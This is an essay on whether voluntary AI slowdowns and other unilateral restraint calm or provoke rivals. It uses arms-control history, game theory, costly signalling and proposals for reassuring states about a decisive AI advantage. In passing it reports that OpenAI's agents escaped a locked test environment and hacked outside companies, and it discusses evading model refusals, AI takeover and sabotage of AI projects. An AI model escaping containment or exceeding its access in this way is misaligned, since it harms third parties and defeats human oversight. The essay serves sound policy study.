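# Whether Voluntary Unilateral Restraint by AI Developers Reduces or Provokes Conflict

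## What unilateral restraint is and who reacts to it

Unilateral restraint in AI means that a state or company gives up or delays an AI capability, a use of AI or a right, without a binding promise of anything in return. People disagree about whether this makes conflict less likely. It may calm rivals by giving them less reason to hurry, or it may tempt them to press ahead while the other party holds back. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work could keep up. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within twenty-four hours. President Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), and the Chinese government also objected.

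Unilateral restraint is much older than AI. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, looks at states that cut or gave up weapons "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". A government that acts alone can act fast and fit the measure to its own circumstances. But no other state has to follow, there is usually no agreed way to check compliance, and the next leader can cancel the measure. Calming a rival is only one of the motives the study lists. Governments have also held back to save money, ease pressure at home or embarrass an adversary.

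### What a party can give up

An AI company can restrain itself by pausing development or by withholding a finished model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos, which it revealed could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Rivals have reason to react differently to these two steps. A company that withholds a finished model still has the capability, so a foreign government that fears the capability has little reason to relax. A competitor seeking the same customers gets an opening in both cases.

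Restraint on use is even narrower. A developer may sell a model but forbid buyers to use it for purposes such as surveillance or choosing military targets. States do something similar when they renounce a single activity. In 2022, for example, the United States gave up destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles.

Finally, a party can give up secrecy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the only step Anthropic takes alone is to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The other two steps need agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. Evaluators matter because rivals who cannot see into a company cannot tell whether it is keeping to the limits it announced, though evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves.

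Some self-imposed limits are not concessions to a rival. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are majority-owned from China and other restricted regions, wherever they operate. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, presented the ban as putting American security first. Anthropic gave up possible customers, but Beijing had no reason to take the ban as a friendly gesture. Limits that a government imposes are not voluntary, though the difference may be hard to see from abroad. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

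Whatever the party gives up, others' response also depends on whether the restraint is conditional, whether they can see it, and how easily the party can reverse it.

Restraint is conditional when whoever adopts it says it will end if others do not follow. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish from unconditional restraint. In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to nuclear tests from 6 August until 1 January, and longer if the United States also refrained. The first five months were unconditional, but the extension depended on the United States, which kept testing. Gorbachev renewed the halt anyway, several times, until February 1987. An offer to stop once others stop is weaker than both conditional and unconditional restraint, since nobody gives up anything until the others accept. An analysis from Fudan University describes an AI proposal of this kind, in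 which leading laboratories in several countries would suspend work together, subject to verification. The reasoning was that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

Restraint in AI development can be hard to observe. Seismographs in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion, but a training run that did not happen leaves no such trace. Without agreed monitoring, other states rely on their own satellites and sensors, unless the restrained party chooses to demonstrate its restraint. Visibility also depends on the observer. Customers know at once that they cannot buy a withheld model, while a foreign ministry may be unable to tell an idle data centre from a busy one.

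A rival may doubt restraint that is easy to reverse. Nikita Khrushchev, an earlier Soviet leader, began a test moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Bidgood and Revill cite Jack Matlock, a former US ambassador in Moscow, who recalled that many of Reagan's officials had this in mind in 1985 and were determined "never to be taken in again". A company can restart a training run on the day it changes its mind, but a government needs much longer to rebuild a stockpile it has destroyed. That is one reason a rival may believe the government's restraint more readily than the company's.

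### Who reacts, and what counts as conflict

A single act of restraint has several audiences, and in September 2026 they reacted very differently. Rival companies' leaders expressed agreement, which falls short of reciprocation, meaning comparable restraint of their own. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips much of the industry depends on, has dismissed the risks as overblown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Investors marked down AI stocks that week. In the United States, Anthropic's home country, President Trump spoke of a hoax, while his adviser David Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks added that they faced enormous product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, which gives the courts a say as well.

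China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). But Amodei had also asked Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a state newspaper's complaint that the essay was "packed with containment provisions". That complaint is mostly about the chips, so it is very little evidence of how China would respond to an American slowdown without such demands.

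"Conflict" can also mean several things. States may enter an arms race, in which each builds because the other does. Companies race commercially for customers, staff and capital, even without hostility between governments. A party with a lead may use coercion, extracting concessions by threat. The most serious possibility is preventive war, in which the attacker strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. With AI, the attacker would fear that a rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else for a long time. A company may also end up in a legal or political dispute with its own government or its customers.

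Restraint can reduce one kind of conflict while provoking another. Suppose a leading American laboratory stops training larger models. A foreign government that feared a decisive American lead has less reason to consider an attack. But a domestic competitor picks up the laboratory's customers, and the US defence department asks why its supplier has stopped. Whether restraint calms or provokes therefore depends on the party and the kind of conflict.

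### The security dilemma and two games

People usually expect restraint to calm others because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they arm in turn. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. States have few such harmless ways to protect themselves. Britain before 1914 needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German trade and colonies, whether or not Britain wanted to. Two governments that want only to keep what they have can therefore become hostile as each arms in response to the other. The problem gets worse when a government is sure that everyone knows its intentions are good, and so treats the other side's arming as proof of aggression.

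Holding back removes part of the cause of a race driven by fear, but it makes it easier for a rival driven by ambition to get what it wants. As a warning, Jervis gives the example of British leaders who, with the First World War in mind, mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances and tried to satisfy them.

Game theory puts the difference in two small tables. Each party either holds back or presses on. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with A's ranking first and B's second. In a prisoner's dilemma each party likes best to press on while the other holds back:

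| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A presses on** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit, each party likes joint restraint best:

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A presses on** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

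In the top row of each game, A has held back. In the prisoner's dilemma, B presses on because that gets B its first choice rather than its second, and B would press on in the bottom row too. If the game is played once, B therefore always exploits A's restraint, whether or not it trusts A. In the stag hunt, B prefers to hold back too if it believes A has done so. If B suspects that A is secretly pressing on, B also presses on, to get its third choice rather than its fourth.

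How confident B must be that A is holding back depends on how much better or worse each outcome is, as well as on how B ranks them. If the stag hunt outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to B, from best to worst, B does better by holding back whenever B thinks it more than 50% likely that A is holding back. If the worst outcome, holding back while A does not, is worth −7 instead of 1, the required confidence rises to 90%, although both parties still prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome. Jervis considers this cost of being exploited the strongest driver of the dilemma. He illustrates it with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

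AI companies and the people who write about them nearly always call their situation a "prisoner's dilemma". Axios explains the term by saying that everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. That is also true of a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a company would still press on if it knew its rivals had stopped. Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. If that assurance would be enough, the two companies are in a stag hunt, and outside inspectors could help a lot. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company with that assurance would press on anyway, and only a rule that bound both companies would help.

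Jervis adds that a prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble a stag hunt when the same parties meet repeatedly with no fixed end, because a party that presses on now loses the other's cooperation later. Splitting one large bargain into many small steps has a similar effect, since each step risks little. Cooperation becomes harder, however, if both parties rank an all-out race last, below even being exploited. The game is then "Chicken", in which each tries to convince the other that it will never yield. Someone who thinks an AI race would end in disaster for everyone in it may well be describing that game.

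### Failing to calm a rival and provoking one

Sceptics of restraint often quote Harold Brown, the US defence secretary who told a House committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog, counts Brown among the supporters of arms control. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) quote the line in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, published by a hawkish American institute, and go further, writing that in many cases American inaction "prompted" adversaries to act.

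That is a different claim, and Brown's sentence counts against it. If the Soviets build regardless of what Washington does, an American cut does not cause them to build. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official whom Trachtenberg and colleagues interviewed, also disputed that kind of reaction, calling it a false premise that the Russians react to the United States.

Restraint provokes a rival if the rival does more than it would have done without the restraint, and fails to calm the rival if the rival does no less. Both claims compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. Knowing that a rival kept going shows only that it didn't stop, since it may have sped up, slowed down or carried on as planned.

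Gorbachev's halt makes a good exercise. The United States carried out more than 20 nuclear tests while the Soviet Union carried out none. These are the yearly counts from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*:

| Nuclear tests | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Soviet Union | 19 | 25 | 27 | 10 | 0 | 23 | 16 |

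The United States kept testing during the Soviet pause. If the pause had provoked it, the number of American tests should have risen above its earlier level of 18, but it fell to 14. The fall is also poor evidence that the pause had a calming effect, because the number was still 14 in 1987, after Soviet testing had resumed. This before-and-after comparison is weak on its own, since other things were changing at the same time, but the American records that Bidgood and Revill cite help somewhat. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the country would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. That reason would have applied with or without a Soviet pause, so the best reading seems to be that the pause had no effect on the number of American tests.

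Researchers can sometimes make better comparisons by looking at what the rival had planned before the restraint, or at how similar rivals behaved when nobody held back. In a laboratory, they can assign restraint at random. To show that restraint provoked a rival, they also need some evidence that the rival saw an opportunity and used it, such as by starting or expanding a programme because the other side had stopped.

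Restraint may slow an arms race even when nobody reciprocates. In 2019 Russia declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which it has since abandoned. Other states did not reciprocate, but the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich thinks the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe while it lasted.

A rival can also gain ground without reacting. If A stops and B continues at the speed it had already planned, B closes the gap. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, objected that an AI moratorium would let China overtake the United States. His objection could be correct even if restraint never provoked anyone. Whether the lost ground leads to conflict depends on what the rival does with its stronger position.

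## Why a concession may reassure a rival or encourage it

Robert Jervis, whose account of the security dilemma explains why restraint might calm a rival, also described how it can encourage one. He set out two models of how governments misjudge each other and drift into war. In the spiral model, two states with modest differences each mistake the other for an aggressor. Each makes threats that confirm the other's fears, and a small quarrel grows into a large one. A concession helps by giving a frightened government less to fear. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight. A concession makes that mistake worse, because the aggressor takes it for weakness and demands more.

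Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, names the models after the two world wars but doubts that either war quite fits. He thinks Hitler would have fought even if every government had judged the others correctly, and that nobody can be sure the British misjudged Germany before 1914. He keeps the models because they summarise two processes that can lead to war.

The deterrence model involves two mistakes, according to *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout from a 2017 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A government makes a concession, wrongly expecting better behaviour in return. Its rival then wrongly expects that more threats will win more concessions, and ignores warnings when the government changes course. If this model applied to AI, a pause would do the most harm later, when the party that had paused warned that it would concede no more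 and its rival didn't believe it.

### Which rivals a concession calms

People who argue over the two models are mostly arguing about what the rival wants, in Jervis's view. The MIT handout lists the facts about a rival that matter:

| Fact about the rival | A concession is more likely to calm it if | A concession is more likely to encourage it if |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | it wants little beyond what it declares | it wants much more than it declares |
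| Self-image | it does not think of itself as an aggressor | it knows that it is one |
| Claims | they are legitimate, or it believes they are | they are illegitimate and it knows it |
| Strength | it is weak | it is strong |
| What it gains | the gain does not help it take more | the gain helps it take more |

A state that knows it is an aggressor assumes that other states know this too, so it takes their concessions as a sign of fear. A state that has forgotten its attacks on its neighbours feels wronged instead, and mistakes firmness for malice. A strong state is more likely than a weak one to believe that it won a concession through its threats rather than the justice of its claim.

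In US-Chinese competition over AI, two of these facts favour the deterrence model. China is strong, and gains in AI may lead to further gains, because AI models help to build their successors. The other facts depend on what the Chinese government wants and how it sees itself, which outsiders can't easily find out. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) points out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Growing hostility doesn't show which model applies either. The United States and Japan took increasingly harsh measures against each other in the 1930s, but Jervis thinks those measures mostly revealed that their goals were incompatible. If Washington and Beijing both speed up their AI programmes, that fits either model.

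Jervis judges that governments overestimate others' hostility more often than they underestimate it. Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defence, once argued that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms, because if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful, it would only have wasted some money. His argument leaves out the possibility that the buildup would frighten peaceful Soviets into arming too.

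Governments also overlook concessions or explain them away. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression on American officials. When Khrushchev cut his armed forces in the mid-1950s, John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, saw a threatening motive behind it. Jervis observes that cooperation lacks the drama of threats and can look like nothing happening. If an AI laboratory quietly cancels a training run, its rivals may be neither reassured nor encouraged to take advantage.

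Some rivals stay afraid whatever anyone concedes, a situation Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma. Two states may both want only safety, but if each feels safe only with the larger army, no arrangement can satisfy both. The same would be true of two governments that each felt safe only when ahead in AI. The government in the lead could reassure its rival only by falling behind, and would then be afraid itself. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, describes a related difficulty in which states know their protective measures threaten others and take them anyway. Explaining one's good intentions does little to stop such a spiral, because it doesn't come from a misunderstanding.

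Since a government can't be sure which kind of rival it faces, Jervis recommends a policy that won't fail disastrously if the guess is wrong. It should combine firmness with promises and a believable willingness to consider the other side's interests. He admits that neither politicians nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

### What a costly concession reveals

The rival is also guessing at the other state's intentions, and a concession can give it information. Friendly speeches reveal little, because an exploiter, a state that wants its rival to lower its guard, makes the same ones as a trustworthy state. The rival can tell the two apart by a costly signal, an act with risks or losses that only a well-meaning state would accept. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater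 risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

Suppose, for example, that mutual cooperation is worth 10 to a trustworthy state, while duping the rival is worth 6 to an exploiter. If a concession means giving up 4, both kinds of state will make it, and the rival learns nothing. If it means giving up 8, the trustworthy state still comes out 2 ahead but the exploiter would lose 2, so only the trustworthy state makes the concession and the rival can believe it. Above 10, neither state concedes. A sacrifice between 6 and 10 distinguishes the two states only because the trustworthy one has more to gain. If the values were reversed, the exploiter would also make any concession that the trustworthy state was willing to make.

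A concession usually carries the risk that the rival will take advantage of it. A company that gives up a product it never expected to sell risks nothing and shows very little about its intentions. To reassure a suspicious rival, a state has to expose itself to some of the harm that the deterrence model predicts. So the most reassuring concessions are often the most dangerous to make to a rival that would exploit them.

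States rarely sort themselves so neatly. A trustworthy government may be too nervous to concede, and an exploiter may accept a loss now for a prize later. Suppose the rival starts out 40% confident that it faces a trustworthy state, and believes that 90% of trustworthy states would make a certain concession, against 30% of exploiters. Out of 100 states, 40 are trustworthy and 36 of those concede. Of the 60 exploiters, 18 concede. After seeing the concession, the rival's confidence is therefore

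0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67.

That would be enough in the stag hunt that required 50% confidence, but not in the riskier one that required 90%. A second concession of the same kind would raise the rival's confidence to 86% and a third to 95%, provided that exploiters who have already faked one concession are no more likely than before to fake the next. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a scheme of graduated concessions in 1962. If the rival expected the first concession and it didn't come, its confidence would fall from 40% to about 9%, since only 4 of the 46 states that refuse are trustworthy.

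All this assumes that the rival sees what happened. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) separates three problems. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, misperception is an unclear view of what the adversary did, and misunderstanding concerns what each side believes about the other's beliefs. A costly concession reduces mistrust, but misperception weakens its effect. This is a serious problem for AI because a pause leaves so little trace. Suppose the rival's spies are right 70% of the time about whether a laboratory has paused. A report of a pause then raises the rival's confidence from 40% to only about 51%, rather than the 67% it would reach if the spies were always right.

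Scholars disagree about how often reassurance can work. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe two camps. "Offensive realists" think that states must assume the worst about each other, so even well-meaning ones end up in conflict. Their critics reply that a rational, well-meaning state should always be able to find a concession large enough to convince its rival but small enough to risk. In the example, this means that a range like the one between 6 and 10 always exists. According to Kydd's result, whether it exists depends on which state has more to gain.

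### Four kinds of cost

What a state pays is only part of the matter. It also makes a difference when it pays, and whether its later conduct changes the bill. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997. One is an expense that is gone for good, and the other is a penalty that falls due only if the state goes back on its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of cost:

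| Kind of cost | When it falls due | Does later conduct change it? | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Sales that a developer loses by withholding a finished model |
| Installment | Later | No | Committed future spending on embedded evaluators |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it falls due only if the state or company breaks its word | The disgrace of breaking a public vow never to use AI against another country's sovereignty |
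| Reducible | Now | Yes, keeping one's word recovers it | Chips placed in another country, which seizes them if their owner breaks its word |

Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's soil to show that it will defend that ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is paid in installments. Installments are less convincing if the signaller can stop them. A company that invites evaluators in but can remove them next year has given up very little so far, and a rival will discount the access it promises for later.

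Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made it more believable only at 10, while reducible costs did so even at 2. The participants were ordinary people judging threats by imaginary countries, whereas a state that holds back is making a promise. The result is therefore at best weak evidence that costs a state can recover by behaving well are an efficient way to make its promise believable.

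### When one state is far ahead

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies these ideas to an extreme case in which the United States is about to get AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage. Other governments may fear that it will use this advantage to end their existence as independent states, which the paper calls "trampling", and may attack first. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince them that it wouldn't do this. It would keep the capability but give up this use of it. Patell and Guest think such restraint would serve the United States' own interests, since a war with a near-equal would be very damaging even if it won.

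Their proposals mostly concern the government, although companies build the AI. They think rivals may not distinguish much between the two. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If that habit persists, rivals may hold Washington responsible for a company's progress even when Washington doesn't control it. A company's restraint might then reassure them too, but only if they believed the government wasn't continuing the work elsewhere.

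The political scientist Robert Powell's 2006 article "War as a Commitment Problem" explains the difficulty. Suppose states A and B share an income of 10 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking the whole 100 and loses 10 in the fighting, so each expects 40 from a war. But from next year A will be strong enough to take everything. A can give B at most 10 this year, which is less than the 40 B expects from war, so B attacks. Both would have done better if A had paid B 4.5 a year for the decade, leaving B with 45 and A with 55. A would promise that, but nothing would make it pay once it was strong. B already has the information it needs, so a signal that only reveals information doesn't help.

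Patell and Guest describe two ways AI makes the problem worse. The first is the power shift problem. How the United States behaves while other countries can hurt it is weak evidence of how it would behave if they couldn't. Penalties also matter less, because a sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. The second is the type shift problem. Theories of signalling usually assume that a state's intentions stay fixed, but governments change, and so do the people in them. A rival may also suspect that Americans will find domination more tempting the closer they come to it.

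Sunk costs fail badly as signals of restraint under these conditions. In the earlier example, the trustworthy state had more to gain from being believed than the exploiter did, but here the aggressive state has more to gain. Suppose a preventive war would mean a loss of 10 for the United States, whatever its intentions. A restrained United States would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 50, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate everyone afterwards, which it values at a further 40. Both would make a concession that sacrificed 8, but only the aggressive state would make one that sacrificed 12, so a rival that understood this should take the larger concession as a bad sign. Patell and Guest prove that no sunk cost can separate the two in their model. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

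Tying hands works differently, because the United States incurs a penalty only if it acts aggressively. If the penalty is 45, a restrained government never incurs it, and an aggressive one also refrains because the penalty exceeds its gain of 40. The rival still can't tell which government it faces, but it no longer needs to know, since both would refrain. If the penalty is only 30, an aggressive government makes the promise, breaks it and still gains 10.

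Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone could be a large enough penalty for breaking a promise. A survey experiment suggests that the shame of breaking one's word can make assurances believable, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States came out ahead. Other countries would want to punish the breach but might no longer be able to. The president would still have some reason to keep the promise, since ruling as a hated tyrant is less attractive than growing rich in peace. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are better because they rest on material losses rather than disapproval, though these losses would also have to exceed the gains from domination.

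Type shift, the possibility that a later government will be more aggressive, makes reassurance harder still. Suppose a rival expects to lose 10 by attacking now and 500 from an American takeover. It attacks if it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 2%. It may fully trust the present American government and still fear that a later one has more than a 2% chance of turning aggressive. Patell and Guest argue that this undermines tied hands as well. That seems too strong, since a penalty big enough to restrain an aggressive government restrains it whenever it takes office. The penalty could still fail if the later government values domination more than anyone had allowed for, or finds a way to cancel it.

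### Promises that nobody could break

The United States could also make trampling impossible, instead of only making it less worthwhile. Patell and Guest call such measures "foreclosure guarantees". The United States could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks, or AI that has them but refuses to use them even when its operator orders it to. A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would be completely reassured.

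To be certain that the United States has no harmful AI models, a rival would have to check the models it knows about and rule out any others. Checking the known models would mean letting foreigners examine systems that the United States wants to keep secret, partly so that others can't copy them. One inspection wouldn't be enough, because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply remove its refusals afterwards. Ruling out unknown models is harder still. Inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing hardware across the United States to show that nobody had trained a powerful model in a secret data centre.

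Engineers would struggle to build the guarantee even if verification were easy. They can't yet make a model refuse reliably, and users often find ways around the refusals. A model that won't design weapons may still make scientific discoveries that lead to weapons, and preventing that would also block much useful science. Because AI helps build the next generation of AI, the model would also have to refuse to help build any successor without the same guarantee. Developers would have to make AI systems' goals hard to change, although many safety researchers want to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A guarantee that reassured foreign governments could therefore raise the risk of an accident that harmed everyone.

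### Measures that fall short of a guarantee

Patell and Guest don't expect any single measure to be enough, so they suggest combining several. Diplomacy is the easiest to begin. A private assurance proves little, because a government can easily give one it doesn't mean. But officials who keep meeting can show that American aims haven't changed since last year, which helps a little with type shift. They can also find out whether the other side believes them. Without such contact, Washington might not learn that its reassurances had failed until the other side attacked.

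A government could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. The United States has already accepted that principle in the UN Charter. But training does not always make a model follow its specification, and officials could rewrite the document. A public procedure for changing it would at least give other countries some warning. Hardware could in theory enforce limits more firmly. Researchers have proposed devices that would stop AI chips they are attached to from running systems with certain abilities, but in 2025 they thought the technology could take several more years. Even then, a model without threatening abilities could do research that others turned into weapons.

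Other measures would make it harder for a president to order a surprise attack. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, which would make it politically damaging not to. The requirement would need careful wording to cover attacks by AI systems, which might be over in an afternoon and involve no soldiers. A bill introduced in 2014, which never passed, covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Covert action is a larger gap. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees beforehand, but in "extraordinary circumstances" can tell only eight congressional leaders and keep the full committees uninformed indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest narrowing these exceptions. They would also give more members of Congress access to the most secret weapons programmes if the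 weapons came from AI.

These steps could frighten the governments that Washington wants to calm, because a new rule about AI-designed weapons suggests that such weapons are on the way. Patell and Guest think the benefit probably outweighs this risk, since the rule is only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near. They also raise a danger similar to the one in the deterrence model. Once the United States shows it can bind itself, adversaries may press it to accept other commitments much less reasonable than respecting their sovereignty.

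If the threat of war became acute, Patell and Guest would consider escrow, a reducible cost in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States loses if it breaks its promise. Money works poorly because the United States could attack the day after getting it back. AI chips may work better. The United States could house a large number of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so it would never need them returned. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy them.

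The stake would have to be large enough to deter an aggressive government and small enough for American politicians to accept, and it is unclear whether any amount would be both. A country with overwhelming power might also take its chips back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and the victim at the same time, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

Two further ideas depend on technology that nobody has built. "Active shields" would be weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a roughly similar rule, under which sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the UN Security Council voted to stop them. Each side would have reasons to trick the sensors, and a false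 alarm could cripple a country that had done nothing. Patell and Guest say that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and that it isn't obvious it should.

### Whether a rival would attack

Patell and Guest think real governments will be uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it to dominate them. That should make them easier to reassure than a rival that is sure of everything it fears. Suppose a rival puts these chances at 20%, 50% and 30%, each assuming the ones before it, and would attack if the total chance of a takeover reached 2%. The total is 3%, so it attacks. If American measures cut the last figure from 30% to 15%, the total falls to 1.5% and the rival holds off, even though the United States hasn't proved its good intentions and the rival still thinks a takeover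 is possible. The promise may not need to last for ever either, if the rival expects to catch up in a few years.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reject this kind of trust. They argue that no state can rely on a rival not to use superintelligence against it, and that American assurances of peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They expect rivals to threaten AI projects with sabotage, and want governments to turn this into a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, with agreed warnings, inspections and escalation steps. Countries with weak AI programmes might choose preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models. Hendrycks and Khoja have a strong case against bare assurances, which Patell and Guest also consider weak. But they don't discuss chips in escrow, or any other promise that carries a penalty for breaking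 it, so their argument doesn't show that reassurance is impossible.

Patell and Guest place Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the other extreme. The group published *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a separate working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AI.

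History gives some support to both views. Jervis argues that states start wars less because they hope to gain than because they are pessimistic about what will happen if they don't fight. In 1941 Japan's leaders thought that giving up China would ruin their country, so they attacked the United States, which was much stronger. In 1904 Japan went to war with Russia even though its army put the chances of winning at fifty-fifty. So a poor chance of winning may not deter a government that expects AI to destroy it. But Jervis also found it hard to see how a nuclear war could begin when both sides knew how destructive it would be.

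Much of the disagreement comes down to how much the rival expects to lose by attacking. The rival that would attack at a 2% risk of takeover expected to lose only 10 by doing so. If it expected to lose 400 from nuclear retaliation, against 500 from the takeover, it would hold off until the risk passed 80%. The sabotage that Delaney describes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* starts with hacking a foreign data centre and extends to bombing the computing and energy infrastructure behind it. If the rival expected to lose only 1 from a cyberattack, a 0.2% risk of takeover would justify it, provided that the attack worked and nobody retaliated. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expresses doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project. If it worked one time in ten, the threshold would go back up to 2%.

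Governments could also try to lower the stakes. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring decisive military power should want states to control its development jointly, because the same belief gives rivals a reason to attack. They call this situation a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would have the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival's head start would matter less. If a country could reduce the harm of a takeover from 500 to 50 in this way, it would depend less on anyone's promises, and the risk of takeover would have to exceed 20%, rather than 2%, before starting a war with a harm of 10 became the better option.

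On these figures, American restraint is more likely to prevent a war than sabotage. War with a nuclear power would do a rival so much damage that it would have to be very frightened to attack, and even partial reassurance can keep its fear below that point. A cyberattack carries so little risk for the rival that even slight suspicion could prompt one, and nothing Patell and Guest propose for the near future would remove that suspicion.

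## Models of an AI race in which one side pauses

A rival that decides not to attack must still decide whether to pause its own AI programme or race ahead. A small model with made-up numbers shows what that choice depends on. Two states choose once, at the same time. A safe win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0. A state that races alone wins, but runs a 15% risk of a catastrophe that costs both states C. If both race, the risk is 25% and each wins half of the safe outcomes. If both pause, there is no catastrophe and each gets 0.5. One state's average payoffs are then:

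| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **State races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.375 − 0.25C |

If the rival pauses, racing is better than pausing when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, or when C is below 2.33. If the rival races, pausing only lowers the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 15%, and racing is better when 0.375 − 0.25C is more than −0.15C, or when C is below 3.75. So if a catastrophe is less than 2.33 times as bad as a safe win is good, racing is best whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.33 and 3.75, each state should pause only if the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. Above 3.75, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

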